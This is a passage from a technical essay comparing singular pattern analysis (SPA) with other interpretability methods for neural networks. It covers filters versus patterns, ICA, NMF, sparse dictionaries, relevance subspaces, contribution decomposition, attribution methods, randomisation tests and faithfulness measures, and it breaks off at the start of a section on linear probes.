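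Images have so many pixels that the number of inputs rarely limits how many patterns SPA can find, though the number of neurons might. The limit is more serious for the activations of a hidden layer. A layer of 500 neurons could represent thousands of features if only a few are present at a time, but an SVD of its activations would give at most 500 directions.

### Filters and patterns

A neuron's weights often don't show the pattern it detects, although we have assumed so far that they do. A better factorisation of the weights can't fix this.

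Haufe and colleagues give a simple example. One channel records a signal s plus a disturbance ε, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance:

x = s(1, 0) + ε(1, 1)

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights have equal magnitude, even though the second channel contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the *filter*, which extracts the signal, and (1, 0) the *pattern*, which shows where the signal appears in the data.

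ICD divides a neuron's activity in proportion to its squared weights, which are 1 and 1 here. It therefore always assigns half of the activity to an input that carries only noise. For s = 0.6 and ε = 0.3, the input is (0.9, 0.3) and the possible splits are:

| Split | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight times input | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight times signal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

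Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use the same example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and treat the last row as the correct attribution. They point out that the w²-rule, which has the same form as ICD, does not recover the signal.

The share assigned to an uninformative channel can exceed half. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier weights the channels in the ratio 1 to 2, so ICD would assign 80% of the classifier's output to the second channel, which has no information about the class on its own. Including that channel does improve the classifier, whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

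ICD's answer of (0.3, 0.3) is a defensible account of which inputs the neuron uses, since changing the second input alone would change the neuron's activity. But SPA claims to find the patterns that a layer detects, and (0.3, 0.3) is misleading about what this neuron detects.

Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a second neuron has weights (0, 1) and outputs ε. At the same input, SPA's leading pattern is (0.53, 0.85), which is mostly the second input, and the Jacobian's is (0.53, −0.85). Neither method returns either of the true patterns, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

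In this case we can find the true patterns by inverting the Jacobian, whose rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1). The columns of its inverse are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A layer usually has fewer neurons than inputs, so its Jacobian has no inverse. For a linear layer with activities v, Haufe and colleagues' general formula is, in our notation,

A = Cov(x) Jᵀ Cov(v)⁻¹

where the columns of A are the patterns. For a single neuron, it reduces to the covariance of each input with the neuron's activity, divided by the variance of the activity.

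Converting filters into patterns requires covariances, which we can't estimate from one input. The weights alone aren't enough, because the same filter can correspond to different patterns in different data. Filters and patterns point in the same direction if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but photographs don't meet this condition because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

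The formula also assumes a linear map, but a ReLU network's map changes with the input. Kindermans and colleagues handle this one layer at a time, estimating one pattern for inputs that activate a neuron and another for inputs that don't. They tested the method on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs in 2017.

One experiment removed each neuron's estimated signal from its input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's activity. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict little. Estimates based on the weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but were barely better than random directions in higher layers. The learned patterns did much better. Filters and patterns therefore seem to differ in real networks too, although the experiment tested each layer's weights separately, not the whole-network gradients that SPA uses.

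A second experiment replaced 9 by 9 pixel patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the patches a method ranked as most important. The network's confidence fell by far the fastest when the patches were ranked by the two-pattern estimates. But the simpler method with one learned pattern per neuron did worse than the w²-rule, so learning patterns from data doesn't always help.

### Independent component analysis

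*Independent component analysis* (ICA) replaces the requirement of right angles with one of statistical independence. It assumes that each data point is a mixture of fixed patterns and that their amounts vary independently. A standard version has two stages:

1. Subtract the mean, find uncorrelated directions with SVD, and rescale the amounts so that each has a variance of one.
2. Rotate the rescaled data until the amounts are as independent as possible.

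SVD lacks the second stage. Many algorithms look for amounts whose distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixing independent quantities usually makes the result more Gaussian. One measure is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian with a variance of one.

In the coin-flip example, the rescaled amounts along the SVD directions have an average fourth power of 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees lowers it to 1, which is as far from 3 as any rotation can bring it. The rotated amounts are p and q, up to order and sign, and their directions are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707).

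If p and q were Gaussian, every rotation would give exactly 3, and ICA couldn't choose between them. Haufe and colleagues avoid this in a simulation with 64 channels by making the signal the only non-Gaussian component, so that any ICA algorithm would reliably find it. This suits their purpose of comparing filters with patterns, but a neural network's features aren't necessarily non-Gaussian.

ICA returns both patterns, in the mixing matrix, and filters, in the demixing matrix. Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting the patterns.

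We can't simply replace SVD with ICA in SPA, because ICA needs many samples and SPA has one input. We could treat the neurons as samples, so that each neuron is one mixture of the patterns. But this assumes that how much a neuron uses one pattern is independent of how much it uses another, and nothing about training makes that likely. Standard ICA also returns no more patterns than there are measured channels.

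### Non-negative factorisation

A singular pattern after the first often has positive and negative entries that cancel, which makes it hard to interpret as part of an image. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) prevents this cancellation by approximating a matrix with no negative entries as a product of two smaller matrices that also have none, so the patterns can only be added together.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply NMF to the activations of image classifiers. To explain a class, they do the following:

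1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut random crops from them and resize the crops.
3. Record the activations of one layer for each crop, averaged over positions, as the rows of a matrix A.
4. Find non-negative matrices U and W that minimise the squared error of A ≈ UWᵀ.

Each column of W is a direction in the layer's activations, called a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. The method requires non-negative activations, which any layer with ReLU provides. Researchers interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

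A ResNet50V2's concepts for the class "chain saw" looked like the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When a ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. This explanation of the mistake is more useful than a heatmap that highlights the astronaut's legs, though a person still has to name the concepts.

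If a concept is unclear, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise an earlier layer's activations on those crops. They judge a concept's importance by how strongly the output depends on the amount of it, not by how easy it is to recognise. In experiments, CRAFT's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a network's decisions in two of three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a longer work on explaining large vision models, describes the same factorisation.

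NMF isn't unique either. In the two-pattern example, the columns of V are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707). NMF could return these patterns, but it could also return (1, 0) and (0, 1), since both columns are non-negative mixtures of those. The second pattern could point in any direction from 45 to 90 degrees. NMF still identifies the first pattern here, and its possible solutions include the true answer, whereas SVD gives a single wrong answer.

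We could also apply NMF to SPA's contribution matrix, although Szymanski and colleagues don't. The entries in each column of V share a sign, so we would flip the signs of the columns for neurons with negative activity, factorise the matrix, and then flip the signs of those neurons' amounts back. The patterns would lie in the input space and every one with a non-zero amount would add to some neuron's activity, which isn't true of singular patterns. But ICD would still have squared the weights, so NMF couldn't recover the lost signs or remove the contributions of noise-only inputs.

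### Sparse dictionaries

A *sparse dictionary* can hold more patterns than there are dimensions. It represents each data point as a mixture of only a few patterns from a long list:

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

The columns of D are the patterns, and z holds the amount of each. A common way to learn both is with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that computes z from x and is trained to reconstruct x as Dz.

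If each data point contains only one of the three earlier patterns, (1, 0), (0.707, 0.707) and (0, 1), all the points lie along three lines. A dictionary with these patterns as its three columns describes any point with a single non-zero number, while the two singular patterns need two numbers for points on the outer lines.

Sparse methods depend on the assumption that few patterns are present. If a data point contains equal amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum points along (0.707, 0.707). A sparse method would report a single middle pattern that isn't there, because one non-zero number is sparser than two.

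*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves that if the data follow a generative linear model and the initial weights are suitable, the encoder's weights give useful information about the signs of the true amounts. This is a theoretical reason to expect autoencoders to work under those conditions, but it doesn't establish whether a real network's activations follow such a model.

### Subspaces that the network uses

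All of these methods can find a direction that varies greatly but has no effect on the output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore use two vectors for each data point. One is the layer's activations a, and the other is the context vector c, which describes how the output responds to those activations. The relevance of a direction u is the product

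(uᵀa)(uᵀc)

so a direction needs both activity and influence to score highly. Their method *principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) finds the perpendicular directions with the highest average relevance. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. If c equals a, meaning that the network responds most to whatever is most active, PRCA is the same as PCA without centring.

Suppose the activations a are always (3, 1) but the output depends only on the second neuron, so c = (0, 2) and the output is 2. Uncentred PCA gives (0.95, 0.32), which is mostly the first neuron, even though that neuron doesn't affect the output. PRCA gives (0.58, 0.81), which bisects the angle between a and c.

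Because of this compromise, the PRCA direction has a relevance of 4.16, more than twice the output, and the perpendicular direction has a relevance of −2.16, which makes up the difference. Neither neuron opposes the output, so negative relevance in the remaining directions doesn't have to mean that the network contains an inhibitory signal.

Chormai and colleagues tested the directions by removing patches of an image in order of relevance and tracking the output. A lower score means that the output fell faster, so the heatmap found more important patches. These are the scores when they kept a single direction, using layer-wise relevance propagation:

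| Direction kept | VGG16 (ImageNet) | NFNet-F0 (ImageNet) | ResNet18 (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

In NFNet-F0, the first PCA direction did worse than a random one, which is good evidence that large activity doesn't imply importance. PRCA did far better there and in VGG16. The difference in ResNet18 is too small to be meaningful, given error bars of up to ±0.42.

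A single direction mixes several visual features. To separate them, Chormai and colleagues developed *disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA), which divides the activations into perpendicular subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some images, while keeping total relevance fairly balanced across the subspaces. Under certain conditions, it reduces to a form of ICA. With four subspaces for the class "basketball", DRSA separated VGG16's heatmap into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

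On VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81 in a version of the patch test that removes patches from all four heatmaps at each step. Random subspaces scored 4.07, and the same method with c replaced by a scored 3.20. On NFNet-F0, that replacement made no difference, as both versions scored 1.96. (The undivided heatmap's 5.97 on VGG16 isn't a fair comparison, because four heatmaps can remove up to four times as many patches per step.)

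DRSA still requires its subspaces to be perpendicular to each other. This is less restrictive than SVD because each subspace can have many dimensions, and features within the same subspace needn't be perpendicular. But two features at 45 degrees to each other can't be in separate subspaces.

### Contribution decomposition

Contribution decomposition, or CODEC, combines a sparse dictionary with a measure of what the network uses. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, factorise contributions, as SPA does, but they are different contributions. SPA splits the activity of many neurons among the pixels of one image. CODEC splits one output among the channels of a hidden layer, for many images. (A channel is all the neurons in a convolutional layer that share a filter.)

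The main experiments use ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

1. For each image, take the score of the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Use integrated gradients with 10 steps to calculate each hidden neuron's contribution to that score.
3. Add up the contributions within each channel, which gives one number per channel and image.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions, with three times as many patterns as channels.

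The patterns, which Melander and colleagues call modes, are groups of channels that tend to raise the network's top score together, and they have no negative entries. On average across layers, the modes explained 85% of the variation in the contributions. The same procedure explained 84% of the variation in activations, so the contributions aren't much easier to compress than the activations.

In every layer tested, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations. But when both were averaged by class, it took more principal components to explain 95% of the variance in the contributions. So each decision seems to depend on a small set of channels, and these sets differ a lot between classes. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relationship was much weaker in later layers.

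The best evidence comes from changing the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that correlated most with it, then removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the top two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Across ImageNet classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a class completely.

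This is much stronger evidence than plausible heatmaps, and SPA has nothing comparable. But contributions have an advantage in this test because they already estimate how much each channel affects the output. One could also remove the channels with the largest average contribution to each class, without decomposing anything, to find out how much the autoencoder adds.

Melander and colleagues also report that contribution modes correlate more with ImageNet classes than activation modes do, particularly in the middle layers, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels. One reason to expect this is that the contributions are to the score of the predicted class, so they depend on which class the network chose. Two images with identical activations would have different contributions if we computed them for different class scores.

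The results for ViT-B, a vision transformer, show why correlation isn't enough. Its activation modes correlated more with the classes than its contribution modes did, but removing the activation modes was less effective. In the deeper half of the network, removing a class's activation modes from the main stream of token features hurt other classes more than the class itself. Removing contribution modes worked better, but not as well as in ResNet-50, perhaps partly because the method adds up contributions over all image positions, which suits a convolutional network better than a transformer.

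The modes were fairly stable when Melander and colleagues varied the autoencoder's random seed and sparsity penalty. A dictionary with only as many modes as channels was less stable in later layers. Larger dictionaries had more modes related to classes, but the extra ones seemed to repeat the same information, so the number of modes isn't an estimate of how many features the layer has.

Calculating the contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card, and training an autoencoder took 3 to 7 minutes per layer. This takes much longer than running SPA on one image, but the same modes then apply to every image. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far only measured how long it takes to compute contributions on Gemma-3n, and haven't trained autoencoders on those contributions.

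### Input space and hidden space

Most of the alternatives to SPA give directions in a hidden layer, which we can't display as images:

| Method | What it factorises | What it requires | Where its directions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Pixels' contributions to neurons, one input | Right angles | Input |
| SVD of the Jacobian | Switched weights, one input | Right angles | Input |
| ICA | Any recorded data, many inputs | Independent amounts | Same space as the data |
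| CRAFT | Activations, many crops | No negative entries | Hidden layer |
| PRCA and DRSA | Activations and the output's response, many inputs | High relevance, right angles | Hidden layer |
| CODEC | Channels' contributions to one output, many images | Few modes at once, no negative entries | Hidden layer |

These methods use feature attribution to map back to pixels. CRAFT and DRSA produce a heatmap for each concept or subspace. CODEC takes the gradient of the output, keeps only the part that passes through a mode's main channels, and multiplies it by the image. In the filter example, this multiplication would assign −0.3 to the noise-only input, as weight times input does, so the map can highlight a distractor even when the mode is useful.

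The resulting map is specific to one image, because the gradient changes with the input even though the hidden direction stays the same. For two CODEC modes related to violins, the highlighted pixels showed things like shiny wood and hands in images from several classes. A person had to compare those images to decide what they had in common.

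## Comparison with feature attribution

SPA contains a feature attribution method, ICD, which splits each neuron's activity among the inputs before the SVD. Other attribution methods do this for a network's output. Most of them also start from the linear map v = ŵᵀx + b̂. They differ in how they handle the bias and in what they compare the input with.

### The common methods in terms of the linear map

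The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, ŵ, which gives the effect of a small change in each input. The sum of its entries has no particular meaning. *Gradient times input* multiplies each weight by its input, and the products ŵⱼxⱼ add up to the activity minus the switched bias.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the neuron's activity, called relevance, and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Under the basic rule, each input to a neuron gets a share of that neuron's relevance proportional to the input times its weight. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out that this gives the same result as gradient times input in networks built from linear layers, ReLU and max pooling.

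We can also split the switched bias by neuron. Each neuron contributes its bias times the gradient of v with respect to its activity. For n₂ in the example network at (2, 1), the only bias that contributes is the 1 in a₂. It reaches n₂ with a weight of −2, so it accounts for the whole switched bias of −2. Full-gradient methods keep these bias terms alongside the input terms, so the total equals v exactly. In a convolutional network, every neuron has a position in the image, so the bias terms can also form heatmaps.

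*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline x̄, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

contribution of input j = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × average of ŵⱼ along the line

The contributions add up to v(x) − v(x̄). On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), a₃ is active for the first third. The weight of n₂ is (−2, −5) there and (1, −2) for the rest, so the average weight is (0, −3). Multiplying each entry by the change in its input, (2, 1), gives contributions of (0, −3). They add up to −3, which matches the change in n₂ from 1 at the baseline to −2 at the input.

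*DeepLIFT* also uses a reference input, but it passes finite differences back through each layer. Its rescale rule replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the activity of a₃ falls by 3 and its output falls by 1, so the slope is 1/3. The result for n₂ is again (0, −3), although the two methods can disagree in deeper networks.

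| Method at (2, 1) | n₁ | n₂ | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | (4, 1) | (2, −2) | Activity minus switched bias: 5 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.67, −0.67) | (0, −3) | Change from the baseline: 0 and −3 |
| ICD | (4.8, 1.2) | (−0.4, −1.6) | Activity: 6 and −2 |

For n₂, the first input's share is positive, zero or negative depending on the method. All three results are calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Gradient times input compares the input with zero and leaves out the bias. Integrated gradients also starts from zero but accounts for how the gradient changes along the way to the input. ICD compares the input with the nearest point where the neuron's linear map is zero.

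### The squared-weight rule

Montavon and colleagues' *deep Taylor decomposition* also passes relevance backwards layer by layer. For each neuron, it chooses a root point where the neuron's relevance is zero, and credits each input with its weight times the difference between its value and its value at the root. With the nearest root, each input's share is proportional to its squared weight, which is the w²-rule.

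ICD is the same rule applied once, to the whole network. To derive this, treat the neuron as a one-layer network with weights ŵ and bias b̂, and set its relevance to its activity v. The nearest root is then c, and the shares are vŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖², exactly as in ICD. (The one extension is that ICD also accepts negative activities.)

Deep Taylor works layer by layer. For n₁ at (2, 1), it would first divide the activity of 6 between the active hidden neurons using the z⁺-rule, a rule for non-negative inputs that makes the shares proportional to the positive products of weight and input. This gives 4 to a₁ and 2 to a₂. Since a₁ depends only on the first input and a₂ only on the second, the final split is (4, 2), compared with ICD's (4.8, 1.2).

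ICD applies the rule only once and passes nothing to another layer, so it avoids a problem with passing relevance through several layers. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if a layer's root points vary with its input, the way they vary affects the relevance that earlier layers receive. One could then justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots.

However, it also means that an ICD heatmap of a single neuron isn't new. Montavon and colleagues describe an older method, sensitivity analysis, that scores each pixel by its squared gradient. ICD multiplies all of those scores by the same number, v/‖ŵ‖², so that they add up to the neuron's activity, v. Szymanski and colleagues normalise the heatmaps for display, which removes this difference, except that the colour changes if the activity is negative.

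Results for sensitivity analysis therefore apply to ICD too. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned most of the relevance to the correct digit, but it did so unevenly and assigned a considerable amount to the image's border, which contained no information. ICD would have produced the same heatmaps. Their best heatmaps came from a version of Deep Taylor that accounts for the range of possible pixel values.

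### Is SPA free of interpretation?

Szymanski and colleagues' claim that SPA involves no interpretation overlooks a second assumption, besides right angles. They criticise Deep Taylor because its results depend on the choice of root point, but ICD chooses one as well. Here are three possible choices for n₂ at (2, 1):

| Zero point | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
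| (2.4, 0.2), the nearest | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| (1.5, −0.25) | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The real neuron has zero activity at all three points, and all three lie in the same linear region as the input, which is Sixt and Landgraf's condition for a valid root. Each split adds up to −2, but the first input's share can be positive, negative or zero.

Choosing the nearest zero is sensible, and doing so for every neuron prevents a researcher from tuning the heatmaps until they look right. Szymanski and colleagues reasonably call c the neuron's "inherent *reference*", since it comes from the network instead of an outside image. But which zero is nearest depends on the units of the inputs, and nothing in the network makes the nearest zero a better choice than another. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that Deep Taylor has no principled way to pick its roots, and I see no reason why ICD would be different.

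Sixt and Landgraf also checked where Deep Taylor's roots fall, using 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network. Under one common rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. For 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so comparing the two points could not explain the output.

### Networks without biases and transformers

Several of these methods agree when the network has no biases. The gradient is then constant along the line from zero to x, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline reduces to gradient times input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that a version of LRP and DeepLIFT's rescale rule, again with a zero reference, also reduce to gradient times input.

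ICD remains the exception. In the bias-free version of the example network at (2, 1), n₂ receives 2 from the first input and −2 from the second. These contributions cancel, so the activity of n₂ is zero. Its ICD vector is therefore (0, 0), which does not show the cancellation.

Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes two uses of bias-free networks with ReLU or a similar activation function. In the first, a network places cells on a two-dimensional map (a UMAP embedding) based on their gene activity. The Jacobian shows exactly how much each gene adds to a cell's coordinates, and averaging over all cells of one type shows which genes group cells of that type together. Researchers usually find the clusters first and then look for genes whose activity differs between them, which doesn't show which genes the network used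 to place the cells.

For the second use, the researchers simulated organisms whose traits depend on their genes in a specified way, so the correct answer was known, and trained a network to predict the traits. Averaging the Jacobian over the test set recovered the separate effect of each gene. They also recovered interactions between pairs of genes by averaging the Jacobian over the possible combinations of the pair. For example, if a trait equals x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 when x₂ is 0 and 4 when x₂ is 1, and the difference of 3 is the interaction.

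This is a better test than judging heatmaps by eye, although real genetic data may be harder to analyze than simulated data. It also relies on comparing maps from many inputs, which SPA does not do.

For transformers, multiplying each token's detached Jacobian by that token's embedding splits the output exactly among the tokens. This is gradient times input in the frozen network. The relevance rules of Ali and colleagues (2022) produce the same kind of split because they also hold attention weights and normalisation factors constant. AttnLRP (2024) instead passes relevance to both factors of a product.

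In the earlier example y = x₁x₂, dividing the relevance equally corresponds to averaging the two frozen maps. The relevances sum to the correct total in every version, so we can't use the total to decide which rule is best.

### Randomisation tests

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this. One compares heatmaps from a trained network with those from a network with random weights. The other compares heatmaps from a network trained on true labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

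Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network.

Szymanski and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with their small 2CONV network. They measured similarity by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. ICD and the first singular pattern correlated highly between networks, so by this test they reflected little of what the network had learned. The second and third patterns had correlations almost as low as those of gradient-based methods, except for the second pattern by narrow significance, whose correlation was similar to that of LRP.

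Deep Taylor did worst, with high correlations whatever the network had learned. Sixt and colleagues explain that this happens because the method's rules multiply one non-negative matrix per layer, and such products tend towards rank one. Suppose every layer divides relevance between two neurons using the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). After one layer, the split is (0.8, 0.2) if all the relevance starts at the first neuron and (0.3, 0.7) if it starts at the second. After ten layers, both splits are about (0.6, 0.4), so the heatmap is nearly the same whichever class we ask about.

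ICD must fail for a different reason, since it uses the ordinary gradient. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that ICD and the top pattern resemble the input image. ICD also squares the gradient, which probably contributes. For a neuron with positive activity, ICD ranks the inputs by the size of their gradients and ignores the signs. If two networks have gradients (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, 1), the rank correlation is −1 for the gradients but 1 for their squares.

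Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect in integrated gradients and gradient times input. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. Comparing ICD with signed gradients is therefore not a like-for-like test, and using absolute values for every method would be fairer.

### Whether low correlations favour the later patterns

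The low correlations of the second and third patterns look like good news for SPA, but they could have less flattering causes.

If two networks had the same second pattern for every image, arbitrary sign flips alone could bring the average correlation down to zero, so a method that ignored the network could pass the test. Sixt and colleagues had a related problem when randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole heatmap. They made each comparison with both the heatmap and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. Szymanski and colleagues don't describe doing this.

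Arbitrary signs can't explain every low correlation. The third pattern in the ranking by narrow significance still had a low correlation, even though multiplying the patterns in this ranking by the sign of the mixing coefficient cancels any sign flip.

Comparing patterns by rank is a problem for both sets. The second pattern in one network might match the third in another, and patterns with close singular values are unstable. One could match the patterns before correlating them, and also compare two networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights. If the patterns of those two networks correlated no better than those of a trained and an untrained network, the low correlations would reflect instability.

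Noise can also produce low similarity between heatmaps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that heatmaps of random noise get excellent scores in randomisation tests, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Low similarity therefore can't distinguish a method that reflects the network from one that produces noise.

They also compared the randomisation tests with occlusion, which covers the highest-ranked parts of an image and measures how the output changes. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored clearly better on occlusion than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation does poorly in randomisation tests.

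Binder and colleagues' other main criticism is of tests that randomise only the top layers. If the unchanged lower layers ignore part of an image, a faithful heatmap should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. This criticism doesn't apply to Szymanski and colleagues' comparison with a fully untrained network, but Binder and colleagues' point about noise does.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* finds that sanity-check results depend on the task and the data, and that even guided backpropagation passes its modified tests.

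The tasks in that 2021 paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a good heatmap should highlight.

How much heatmaps appear to change also depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and measured how much the SplitLRP heatmaps changed. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and a measure based on edge directions gave 0.99, which indicates almost no change, but structural similarity was 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests a large one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately omits structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses the rank correlation of absolute values instead.

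### Impossibility results

Even an attribution that depends on the network in the right way may not answer the questions people ask of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its contributions add up to the output minus the average output over a chosen set of baselines.
- It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

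Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as flexible as typical neural networks, such an attribution can be no better than random guessing at showing whether raising an input raises the output, or whether the input matters at all near x. For any attribution, many pairs of models share it but behave completely differently near x.

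The example network shows both failures. Integrated gradients gave the first input of n₂ a contribution of zero, but raising that input by 0.1 raises n₂ by 0.1. It gave the second input of n₁ a contribution of −0.67, but raising that input raises n₁. The contributions include the effect of a₃, which is active near the baseline but inactive near (2, 1).

ICD falls outside the theorem because it is neither complete nor linear. It isn't complete in the theorem's sense because it has no baseline to choose. It isn't linear because the credit it gives x₁ changes when another term is added to the function. For v = x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), the ICD vector is (0.6, 2.4), so x₁ receives 0.6, but it would receive 1 if the function were x₁ alone.

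That doesn't help ICD much, because squaring the weights already hides whether raising an input raises or lowers the activity. ICD does show whether a tiny change in an input matters, as long as the neuron's activity isn't zero.

The gradient gives the correct answer to both questions for very small changes and, in a ReLU network, for any change that stays within the linear region. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observing the outputs. This takes more computation but gives a direct answer.

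*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which is that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not of a sum. If two pixels are always equal, for example, one network might use only the first and another only the second. The networks make identical predictions, but a faithful ranking has to differ between them. SVD doesn't avoid this, because its patterns come from each network's weights and would differ in the same way.

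### What the patterns add

An attribution heatmap explains one output. SPA summarises the heatmaps for a whole layer, 1,000 of them for VGG16's output layer, and shows which patterns several neurons share and which distinguish them. Szymanski and colleagues displayed SPA next to the gradient, Deep Taylor, integrated gradients and LRP, and argued that the other methods don't break the representation into components as comprehensively. That is true when SPA is compared with a single heatmap, but the advantage comes from the SVD, which can be used without ICD.

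We could fill the contribution matrix with any other attribution. For the example network at (2, 1), gradient times input gives the columns (4, 1) and (2, −2). The singular patterns of that matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values of 4.47 and 2.24, whereas SPA's patterns are (0.957, 0.290) and (−0.290, 0.957). Gradient times input keeps the signs of the contributions, but it leaves out the biases and assigns zero to black pixels. The choice of attribution therefore affects the patterns at least as much as the decision to use SVD.

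Attribution methods have practical advantages. Most need a single backward pass to explain one class, while SPA needs 1,000 for the output of VGG16. Methods with a baseline also let researchers ask a specific question, such as how an image differs from a blurred copy of itself. Researchers have also tested attribution methods far more than SPA. For example, nobody seems to have covered the pixels that a singular pattern highlights and measured the effect, although this would be easy.

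### Measuring faithfulness

Such a test would still leave open what counts as a good result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines several measures that can disagree. A good explanation should have high *comprehensiveness*, which is the drop in the output after removing the inputs it selects, and low *sufficiency*, which is the drop after keeping only those inputs.

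Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, and an explanation selects only the first. The explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score because keeping only that input preserves the output, but it gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score because removing that input also preserves the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related test that starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first. The review also treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

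Removing inputs can also produce images or texts unlike any in the network's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated error, and requires the model to have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, gradients fail the first requirement because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that remove inputs fail the second unless the model's training included inputs with parts missing.

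The size of a feature's effect is also easier to predict than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features inside a language model. With a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) with their direction, but the classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

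## Comparison with probing

A linear probe starts from a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun, and finds a corresponding direction in the hidden layer. Singular value decomposition complements probing by finding directions in the input, called singular patterns, but it doesn't identify what property each one represents.

### Training and reading a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the standard recipe:

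1. Run the network on many labelled inputs and record the layer's numbers, h, for each one.
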